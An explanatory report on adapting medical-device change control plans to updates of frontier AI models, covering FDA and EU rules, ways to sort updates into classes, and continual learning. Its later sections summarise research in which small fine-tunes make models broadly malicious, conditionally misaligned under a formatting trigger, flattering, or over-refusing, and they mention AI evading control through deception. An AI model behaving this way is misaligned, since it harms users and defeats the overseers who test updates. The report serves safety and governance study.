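# Pre-authorized change envelopes for general-purpose and frontier AI models

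## What a pre-authorized change envelope is

A pre-authorized change envelope is a set of future changes to a product that someone with authority over the product has approved in advance, together with the limits and tests each change must meet. A change that falls inside the envelope and passes its tests can be released without a new approval, but one that falls outside goes back for review. US medical device law has allowed this kind of advance approval since December 2022, and the EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems.

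Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, change much more often than medical devices do, through safety fixes, edited instructions, short rounds of extra training and new tools. It is an open question whether regulators or developers could write workable envelopes for these updates. The medical-device version is the natural starting point because it already has a statute, official guidance and a few years of use.

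### One approval, one version

A regulator approves the product it has examined. That works well enough for a hip implant, but software makers keep changing their products, and machine learning software could in principle improve with every new batch of data. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this creates for medical AI. Under traditional rules, a manufacturer can "lock" its model, but then performance may decay when the device meets situations unlike its training data, and new data that might have helped goes unused. The manufacturer can instead file again after each significant change, but approval sometimes takes more than a year.

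Manufacturers file a lot. By the end of 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,678 devices through premarket approval, its route for the riskiest products, and manufacturers had submitted 53,315 supplements to those approvals. That comes to about 32 per device. (The paper prints the average as 3,177, evidently missing a decimal point.)

The FDA suggested an alternative in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress made it law in 2022. Under section 360e-4 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, once the FDA has approved a "predetermined change control plan" for a device, the manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with the plan.

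Two of the conditions matter well beyond medicine. The first is that the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product authorized by promising to fix it later. The second applies to 510(k) clearance, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, the "predicate". The manufacturer must compare its device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the predicate's own plan. Otherwise a product line could change a great deal through small steps, each compared only with the one before.

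The FDA issued final guidance on how to write these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), keeps the same three-part structure. It also covers labeling, quality-system duties and when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

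### The three parts of the device plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes hypothetical software for intensive care units. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from the bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when its AI model detects the onset of physiologic instability. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

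The plan opens with a *description of modifications*, a list of the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for each. The FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer must also state whether software or a person will apply each change, whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own, and how often updates will come. Changes that qualify include retraining on new data from the same kind of patient and accepting the same signal from a different make of equipment. Every change must keep the device within its intended use, the medical purpose that the FDA authorized.

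The next part, the *modification protocol*, sets out how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It covers data handling (test data must stay separate from training data), the retraining method, performance evaluation, and how the manufacturer will update devices and tell users. Its central element is the acceptance criterion, a test result fixed in advance that a change must reach before release. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA's suggested questions for this part include whether the manufacturer has a plan for rollback (returning to an earlier version).

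For the alarm software the acceptance criterion has two halves. The false-alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount. Meanwhile sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the software catches, must stay within a "non-inferiority margin" of the original device's sensitivity. Write *s₀* for the original sensitivity, *s₁* for the new one and *z* for the margin, and the manufacturer has to show, with statistical confidence, that

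*s₁ > s₀ − z*

The FDA leaves the values as letters. If *s₀* is 90% and *z* is 2 percentage points, the retrained model must catch more than 88% of emergencies. Comparing each update with the original limits how far small losses can add up. Suppose each of five updates lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the one before it, all five could pass, and sensitivity would fall to 82.5%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because it would lower sensitivity to 87%. The FDA asks for testing against both the original device and the latest modified one.

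The last part is the *impact assessment*. The manufacturer compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of the unmodified device, explains how the protocol's tests control the risks, and considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect would be. For the alarm, the obvious risks are missed emergencies and worse performance for some groups of patients. Three planned changes make three pairs to check for interactions, and twenty make 190, which is a good practical reason to keep the list short.

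The FDA then describes two ways the example could turn out. In the first, the manufacturer retrains the model according to the protocol, false alarms drop, and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the label, tells users, documents the change in its own quality system, and releases the updated model without filing anything new with the FDA.

In the other example, the manufacturer also retrains the model by the protocol, and the false-alarm rate and sensitivity stay the same. But the new model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not do. The manufacturer wants to advertise this. Its plan contained no methods for testing such predictions, so it needs a new marketing submission.

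This outcome is the more instructive one for general-purpose AI. The manufacturer made the planned change, which also produced an ability it had not planned. A condition that takes a change out of the envelope is called a trigger. In the FDA's example, the trigger is the manufacturer's wish to put the new ability on the label. That is sensible for a bedside alarm, since an ability the alarm never displays does little harm or good. But with a general-purpose chatbot, any user who thinks to ask can use an ability that the developer never announced or even noticed.

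The FDA would generally consider a device that departs from its plan "adulterated" and "misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself. Device changes too minor to need a submission don't go in the plan, and the manufacturer documents them instead.

### How far the device precedent goes

Carvalho and colleagues counted 1,016 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by the end of 2024, only 15 of which had a change control plan. In November 2024, FDA official Jessica Paulsen told an advisory committee that the agency had not yet authorized an adaptive device, meaning one whose model keeps changing in use, MedTech Dive reported.

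Regulators still like the idea. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized a document on how agencies can adopt these plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included final guidance on plans for medical devices in general.

The precedent does not extend to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. No medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way, MedTech Dive reported after the FDA opened the subject for comment in August 2026. The FDA discussion paper covers foundation models (general models on which other companies build products) and AI agents, but it makes no new policy. One option under discussion is filing a model's details with the agency, which would not authorize the model for any device use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Each device maker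 would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. Monitoring after release might also have to cover both the device maker's model and the foundation model beneath it, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

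### The European rule

The EU's counterpart is Article 43(4) of the AI Act. Before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as a tool for screening job applicants or scoring credit, the system has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

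The EU AI Act follows the same principle as the FDA. It requires providers to document the technical means by which their systems will stay compliant, but it has no protocol as detailed as the FDA's. It defines a substantial modification as, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Carvalho and colleagues object that this definition gives manufacturers no objective way to tell which changes will pass. They contrast it with the FDA's detailed advice and point out that the European Commission still has to produce guidelines on the matter under Article 96.

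Article 43(4) covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. Those models fall under a separate chapter of the Act that requires no conformity assessment, so a planned change needs no exemption from a new one. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's general-purpose model can plan changes to its tool but may have little say over when the underlying model changes.

### What a deployed frontier model consists of

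The bedside alarm has one model and one job, but a general-purpose AI system that people use through a chatbot or programming interface has several parts, and the developer can change each of them separately. For an envelope, an "update" is any change to the deployed model or to the system around it.

The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer sets them in a long main training run and then adjusts them in post-training, which includes fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). To update the weights, the developer does more post-training, tests the result and replaces the old version. Even a small fine-tune with a narrow aim, such as making the model refuse a certain kind of request, can change weights throughout the model.

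The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It might cover tone, forbidden topics and the available tools. Because it is plain text, an employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

*Scaffolding* is the software that gives a model tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. Developers update it like any other program. Outside companies also write scaffolding, so a model's developer never controls all of it.

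*Inference settings* govern how the model runs while it answers. They include how much computing power it may use on a question (its inference compute), how much text it can take in at once, and whether the service uses a compressed copy of the weights to save money. Changing one usually just means editing a configuration file, and users may never hear about it.

*Safeguards*, the measures that limit harmful use or behavior, are harder to locate in one part of the system. Refusal training changes the weights, some rules are in the system prompt, and access limits are in the account system. Classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that screen requests and answers, run alongside the main model. A developer can update a safeguard directly, by retraining a classifier or changing the threshold at which it blocks a request. The developer can also weaken one by accident, for example by releasing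 new weights that produce answers unlike those the classifier was trained to catch.

The baseline is the approved version against which later changes are judged. For the alarm software, it is a device with a measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate. For a frontier model, it would have to include the weights, prompt, scaffolding, settings and safeguards, because a developer who recorded only the weights could change the product substantially without departing from the record.

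### Who approves the envelope

The question is whether anyone can set limits and tests in advance that let routine updates through quickly and send risky ones to a full assessment, meaning all the risk tests and analysis that a new frontier model gets. This question has two versions, and people who discuss envelopes for AI do not always make clear which they mean.

In one version, a regulator approves the envelope, as the FDA does for medical devices. The envelope has to be attached to an initial approval of the model itself. The EU does not require such approval for general-purpose models, and US federal law has nothing like device authorization for them, so this version would need new law.

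In the other, which a company could start using immediately, a developer issues an envelope to itself, perhaps as part of its safety framework, the published policy that commits it to certain safeguards at certain levels of capability. Its own staff then decide that an update is minor and needs no outside review, which is known as self-certification.

The difference lies mostly in what the regulator does before and after a change, rather than in who runs the tests. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer does the testing, and the FDA does not intend to re-review changes made in line with the plan. The agency examines the limits and pass marks before any change happens, and if it finds the plan inadequate, it can authorize the device without it. For devices on the premarket approval route, it must refuse the plan if the manufacturer's quality controls fall short. Breaking the plan afterwards has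 legal consequences.

A developer that writes its own envelope also sets the thresholds its updates must meet. Unless a law binds the developer to what it wrote, it can widen the envelope when an update it wants to ship doesn't fit.

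## Stating what was approved when a model has no fixed purpose

The regulator or developer that approves an envelope first has to write down what it is approving. For a medical device, that statement is the intended use. A general-purpose model has no intended use, which causes much of the difficulty in applying the device plan to frontier models.

### What an intended use pins down

In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for managing insulin, along with a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the patients are adults with type 2 diabetes who report their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The app then gives an insulin instruction, which is correct if it follows the treatment plan that the patient's own clinician set up in the software.

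Those few facts make a short change plan possible. UpDoc may add newly approved insulins, translate the app into Spanish, or take glucose readings from a new monitor. After each change, the software must pass every automated test, the error rate for unit conversions must be zero, and imported data must exactly match what a patient would have typed in. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. As usual, the FDA (2025) also requires in its clearance letter a new filing for any major change in intended use.

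Most manufacturers can't promise a perfect score, and the bedside alarm's pass mark was a percentage. The intended use also defines the population over which that percentage is calculated. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of simple health questions correctly and 60% of complicated ones. If nine in ten questions are simple, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. An update then raises the score on simple questions to 97% and lowers the score on complicated ones to 50%. Overall accuracy rises to 92.3%, so the update passes.

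But if only half the questions are simple, the old version scores 77.5% and the new one 73.5%, so the same update fails. The developer can't tell which result applies without knowing who is asking and what they ask.

The maker of a hospital alarm knows what the device is for, but a frontier developer has millions of users it never meets, who want poems, contracts, computer code and advice about chest pain. Many of these requests have no reference standard, since two good lawyers will draft the same contract differently. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, frontier models also typically have applications that nobody can readily predict before development, and some may remain unknown afterwards.

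### Usage policies

A chatbot's closest equivalent to a device label is its usage policy, in which the developer lists what customers may not do with the model. UpDoc's label rules out patients with type 1 diabetes, and a usage policy can similarly rule out weapons development. The developer can also close an account for violating the policy.

A usage policy governs users, so a developer could update to a model that is far more capable, or far easier to trick, without changing the policy.

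Users also do what the policy forbids. Even for devices, the FDA doesn't rely on the label alone to determine intended use. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), an FDA briefing for its outside advisers, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labeling. Evidence of that intent can include the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. In one study that MedTech Dive cited, nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for mental health. A chatbot's developer ought to include those people in its test population even if its policy forbids using the chatbot as a therapist.

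### Behavior specifications

Some developers publish a behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how they want their models to act. It covers ordinary conduct, including honesty, tone and how to handle a medical question, more fully than the other substitutes do, and it describes the model itself.

A behavior specification is hard to turn into tests. "Be honest" has no pass mark until someone picks the test conversations, the graders and the threshold, and picking the conversations means deciding again which users count. OpenAI's specification already discouraged flattery in April 2025, when the company released a GPT-4o update so flattering that it had to withdraw it. None of the company's release tests measured flattery.

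A developer can also rewrite its specification at any time, so the baseline would have to include a dated copy. Otherwise, the developer could edit the specification to match an update that departed from it.

### Ceilings on named capabilities

A capability ceiling limits how well the model may do in a named area, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Updates go through as long as none pushes the model's score above the limit. A ceiling has an advantage over the alternatives so far because it concerns the most the model can do, which the developer can measure without knowing the mix of users.

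It does need a good measurement. *Legal Considerations* notes that capabilities are far harder to measure than training compute, and that benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to build. The paper also objects that developers generally can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. That is a problem for rules about training, but much less of one for rules about updates, because the developer can test the updated model before releasing it.

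Ceilings can also become outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "supercomputer" by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, leaving controls that were "ineffective at best" for several years. A ceiling on an AI capability could likewise become outdated once freely available models pass it, and would then mostly hold back harmless updates.

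The larger gap is that ceilings don't measure safeguards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, counted a model as dangerous even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse. That makes sense for deciding which models to watch, but an update can damage a model's refusal training without changing its underlying ability. The model would still be under its ceiling, but anyone who asked could now get the dangerous help. An envelope built on ceilings therefore needs a separate measure of how well the safeguards hold.

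### Fixing the purpose in the downstream application

Another option is to leave the general model without a purpose and assign one to each product built on it. The FDA takes this approach. The agency "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a line quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account of the agency's latest paper by the medical software consultancy Innolitics.

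The FDA has worried for some time that generative models make a device's purpose hard to keep fixed. At the November 2024 meeting of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, FDA division director Aldo Badano said that defining a product's intended use was one of the scientific challenges, because inputs and outputs are open-ended, RAPS reported. The FDA's briefing for that meeting gives two examples. Software that summarizes a doctor's conversation with a patient might hallucinate a diagnosis that nobody raised. The FDA generally leaves alone an app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs, but if its maker rebuilt it on a generative model, the app might start steering patients toward a different combination.

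In response, the committee asked that each submission describe specific use cases and the care setting, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024). Members thought the right metrics would depend on the use, such as sensitivity and specificity for a diagnostic device. They also called change control plans a useful framework for monitoring devices across sites. The committee met again in 2025 to discuss mental health devices, including a hypothetical language-model therapy for major depression. At that meeting, the FDA described its change-plan guidance as critical for AI device submissions, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*.

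The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released in August 2026, describes a "competency-based" assessment the agency is considering. Because nobody can test every conversation a device might have, the assessment would resemble the way doctors are tested, without covering every case. It would have ten elements, including recognizing emergencies and staying within scope when a user tries to trick the device. Refusing too much would count as a failure. Where a question has no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician, Innolitics reports. After a change, the manufacturer could rerun the benchmarks and compare the results with the original ones, possibly under a change control plan.

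This is the best available answer to the missing reference standard, and something like it could work for general-purpose models in some areas. But it depends on the device having a defined scope. Medical boards examine doctors on medicine, while a chatbot would need an exam for every profession whose work people bring to it, and more for tasks that belong to no profession.

The FDA received hundreds of comments on its discussion paper (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. It also notes that the FDA authorized change control plans as early as 2020, well before Congress wrote them into law, so individual decisions may again come before the rules.

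Whether any generative device already has a change plan depends on whether UpDoc's software counts as one. In June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance for what the company calls the first device software with patient-facing large language models, McGuireWoods reported. If that was the December clearance, a device with a language model has an authorized change plan. But in September a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI-enabled device.

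Both statements could be true. The FDA uses that term for devices in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". In UpDoc, the conversational part collects data and fixed rules calculate the dose, so the FDA may not count it as such a device. The agency hasn't explained this, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) could not establish whether the June announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one.

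UpDoc is weak evidence that a change plan can handle updates to a language model. The FDA's public documents on the device do not name a foundation model, prompt or model version, and the plan's five categories of change do not include replacing the model. The plan is strict about the part of the product that calculates doses, but Innolitics argues that the main language-model risk is that the model will pick the wrong facts out of what the patient tells it.

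Like the hiring-tool company, the device maker depends on a supplier that can change the model. Under the FDA's long-standing view of off-the-shelf software, the maker is still responsible for the device. The 2026 paper asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to model updates that someone else makes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate for advance notice of changes and for "version pinning", which keeps a product on one version of the model.

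People also use chatbots directly, without a downstream product. Someone seeking help with a weapon is unlikely to use a specialized product such as an insulin app.

### Covering only catastrophic risks

A developer can list the disasters to guard against even if it can't list all of a model's uses. Executive Order 14110 named three dangers as examples: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models similarly has developers state in advance when they would accept such risks. A developer can test whether an update makes its model more useful for building a weapon without knowing what other people use it for.

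The reply is right on its main point. A regulator that wanted to approve envelopes for frontier models should probably start with a short list of catastrophic outcomes. The list can stay the same from one update to the next, and few people would want to leave those outcomes out.

It doesn't replace everything that an intended use provides, though. The maker of an alarm can compare its alerts with real emergencies. Model developers hope never to see a real biological attack, so they test for a proxy instead. *Legal Considerations* describes risk as even harder to measure than capability.

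"Ruled out" is also a claim about the worst user, and ordinary sampling reveals little about that person. If a developer tests 3,000 randomly drawn requests and the model never gives harmful help, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. That rate would be excellent for an alarm. But a model that gets a million such requests a year could still give harmful help up to 1,000 times, and people with bad intentions don't choose their requests at random.

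The harder problem is that the list leaves out some ways an update can make a model worse. Suppose an update makes a model flatter its users, praising bad business plans and agreeing with delusions. Its scores on weapons, hacking and evading control don't change, so the update is inside the envelope. An update that makes the model more confident and more often wrong about chest pain would also pass. So would one that makes it refuse all chemistry homework, because refusing more doesn't raise its scores for dangerous capabilities. The bedside alarm's plan avoided that last problem by requiring both fewer false alarms and nearly the same sensitivity.

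The FDA would not catch the flattery or the bad advice either, because it doesn't currently oversee general consumer chatbots. The harm to any one person may be small or serious, but a single update can reach every user within days.

A defender of the narrow envelope can answer that product liability and consumer law exist for ordinary harms, and that no single approval has to cover everything. That is reasonable as long as nobody overstates what the approval covers. The holder of a device plan has to keep the device safe and effective for its purpose. Under a catastrophe-only envelope, the developer would have shown only that an update did not measurably worsen a few named dangers, but most users will take "pre-authorized" to mean much more. Flattery and medical advice need their own tests. These would most likely come from the behavior specification, provided the developer records, next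 to each pass mark, which conversations it tested and why it chose them.

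## Sorting updates into classes

After recording a baseline, the developer or regulator has to list the kinds of update it expects and decide how much testing each kind needs. The maker of the bedside alarm could name every change it planned. A frontier developer releases too many updates for that, so it has to group them into classes. For example, bug fixes might go out after a quick check, while a new tool might get a full assessment. Sorting updates this way only saves work if someone can put an update in the right class before running all the tests on it.

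### What 143 changelogs show

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, sorts real updates into eight archetypes. The updates come from 143 changelogs, the notes in which developers announce changes, from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. The paper matches each archetype with the sources of systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice. Systemic risk includes harm that spreads because many products depend on one model, so an update can increase it just by making the model available in more places.

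On this count, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features, improving capabilities or expanding deployment. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. Neither percentage matches a whole number out of 143 (for example, 87 updates would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%), perhaps because some updates were counted under more than one archetype. These figures are based on the type of each update, so they show what developers release but give little information about how often an update did harm.

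The researchers also found that updated models were more accurate than their initial releases, by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. Those gains built up over all of a model's updates, so they can't be attributed to particular archetypes.

The Future Society proposes three levels of scrutiny. An update that expands capabilities, adds features or brings a model to a new platform would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. The Future Society's examples are longer outputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's Le Chat and the Gemini app for iPhones. Minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. Regulators would encourage safety improvements, though The Future Society doesn't specify a test these would have to pass.

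The top level is very broad. It covers nearly the same updates as the 61.1%, which would mean about 87 comprehensive assessments in 16 months, or roughly one a month for each developer. An iPhone app brings in more users but doesn't change what the model can do. An envelope could save the most work at the middle level, but "minor" describes how an update looks before anyone tests it. The Future Society concedes that the hard part is measuring changes well enough to catch any large capability jump.

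Changelogs are also incomplete, because developers write them and choose what to include. The Future Society estimates that there were hundreds of updates in 2024, so its sample probably missed many. Changelogs describe the changes a developer meant to make, so they omit side effects that nobody noticed. *Silent Revision* (2026), which looked for undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, found that one developer had dropped a commitment to enable external research and government access without mentioning it in the changelog. Outsiders would have a much harder time spotting an unannounced change to a model than one to a policy document, because anyone can compare two versions of a document.

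Such changes also make other people's risk estimates unreliable. *agent-risk* (2026) describes how to use logs of an AI agent's past behavior to estimate the risk of changing it. If a supplier quietly replaces a model but keeps its name, the old logs no longer represent the system.

### Small fine-tunes with wide effects

Updates are hard to sort because small ones can have large effects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security holes the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

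*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original team saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. When the team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The two updates contained nearly identical code and could not have been told apart by size.

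In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether the effect was specific to code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, a model asked for ways to make quick money suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data is more likely to miss them. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

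The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its original training text, and some are malicious. Training can easily make bad car advice more likely by strengthening a malicious persona, but this also strengthens the persona's other habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Removing a persona component from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

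Wang and colleagues repaired the damage with even less data, bringing the insecure-code model's misalignment down to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. But a repair like this may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The models could pass the usual test questions and still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

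The same thing happened when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data, with insecure code making up 20%. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. With the Python formatting instruction, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%.

### The same update on different models

Suppose a developer has tested a fine-tune thoroughly on one model and wants to apply it to the next. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on the same thirteen datasets with the same training settings. They measured eight behaviors before and after, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. If *r₀* is the rate of a bad behavior before fine-tuning and *r₁* the rate afterwards, their score is

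*Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)*

This score is the increase in the misbehavior rate after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that goes from 10% to 55% scores 0.5, because its rate rose 45 points out of a possible 90.

Averaged over datasets and behaviors, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since its results on ordinary capability tests fell by almost seven percentage points. Qwen's score may be low because the fine-tuning method left parts of its unusual architecture untouched. Even without those two models, the scores ranged from 0.079 to 0.306. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

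A single overall score can also put two different updates in the same class. Models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset averaged zero on the original eight questions, yet the fine-tuning moved the discrimination measure by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

A model's earlier training also affects what an update does. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tune to snapshots of a model from different points in its main training run. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can link two behaviors, so that a later fine-tune on one brings out the other. The same update may therefore need a different class when applied to a newer model.

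*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the spread of a behavior outside the training domain closely tracked how well the model had learned it inside the domain, with an R² of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Adjusting the training settings generally couldn't limit the spread without also making the model learn the behavior less well, so a developer can't count on a gentler fine-tune to keep the effect narrow.

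Frontier developers don't set out to teach dangerous advice, and the experiments give some reassurance about clean data. Wang and colleagues found that training on correct answers did not produce broad misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues found almost no effect from matched harmless datasets. But it's hard to tell by looking whether data is clean. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes small, factually defensible datasets on subjects such as musical taste and workplace HR policy that passed moderation and still shifted models' ideology on topics the training never mentioned. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that benign fine-tuning can also erase a behavior that the developer trained in earlier. That would matter a great deal if the behavior was refusing to help with weapons.

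### Short training runs and capability

The evidence on capability is coarser because it comes mostly from comparing successive releases. The benchmark gains that The Future Society reports, for example, came from updates to already released models.

A comparison like that doesn't isolate the effect of a short post-training run, because more inference compute or better tools can also raise a score. But the gains are still evidence against reserving full assessments for entirely new models. A developer could use its own records to measure the effect more cleanly, by comparing a model's dangerous capability scores before and after each round of post-training.

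### Three ways to draw the classes

The simplest method is to classify an update by the part of the system it changes. New weights might get heavy scrutiny, new tools somewhat less, and system prompt edits a quick check. The developer's release software can detect which part changed, which leaves little room for dispute. But the Python formatting instruction in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment was a few lines in a system prompt, so it would get only a quick check under this rule. Adding it raised GPT-4o's share of misaligned answers from almost none to more than a fifth by exposing a fault that earlier fine-tuning had caused.

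Another method is to classify updates by the computing power they use. The European Commission used this measure in its draft guidelines for the related question of when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible as a provider. The draft threshold was one-third of the training threshold for a general-purpose model, or about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes several points on which the Commission changed its position in the final version of July 2025.

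Developers can log compute easily, but the fine-tunes that cause emergent misalignment use very little of it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose that 6,000 examples average 500 tokens each and the model has 70 billion parameters. The run then takes

*6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations*

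That is less than 1/2,000 of the Commission's draft threshold. A compute rule would allow it without a full assessment, but would require one for a long, probably harmless run that improved the model's Welsh.

The third method classifies updates by purpose, which manufacturers must also state in an FDA device plan. Purpose helps determine which tests to run, since an update meant to improve chemistry answers needs chemistry tests. But it is the weakest of these methods for deciding how much scrutiny an update gets. A fine-tune to match a company's HR policy sounds routine, yet *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* shows that such data can change a model's politics. The developer also chooses the description, and has an incentive to choose one that leads to a faster release.

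A workable scheme would let any of these facts raise an update's class but never lower it. Every change to the weights would get a broad set of behavioral tests, however few training examples it used. A large training run or a new tool that lets the model act in new ways would get a full assessment. The declared purpose could add tests but not remove any. The light class would then be much smaller than The Future Society's, covering changes such as fixing a crash in the app or changing the color of a button. The broad tests would have to be fast and cheap, since the developer would run them on almost every update.

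### Models that learn while people use them

All of these methods require separate updates, and updates are already becoming more frequent. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). With continual learning, a model's weights would change as it served users, so there would be no separate release to stop and test.

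This is different from the memory features in current chatbots, which store text that the developer or user can delete. When Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, wrote in December 2025, no lab had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use in this way. The following July, results on a board-game benchmark suggested that AI still struggled to learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But there are strong commercial reasons to build such a model. For example, users would like a coding assistant that stops repeating a mistake after they correct it.

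*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how learning from users could go wrong without anyone attacking the model. For example, a coding assistant refuses to explain a software exploit, and the user replies that they are a security professional, which is usually true. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually learns to comply when they object to a refusal.

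Daily changes can be too small to detect and still add up to a large one. Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests at first, and the rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. A developer would need about 380,000 test requests for each version to detect one day's change with reasonable confidence. After 180 days the refusal rate is 77%, and a hundred requests to each version would be enough to show the difference from the approved model. To make that comparison, the developer would have to keep a frozen copy of the approved model.

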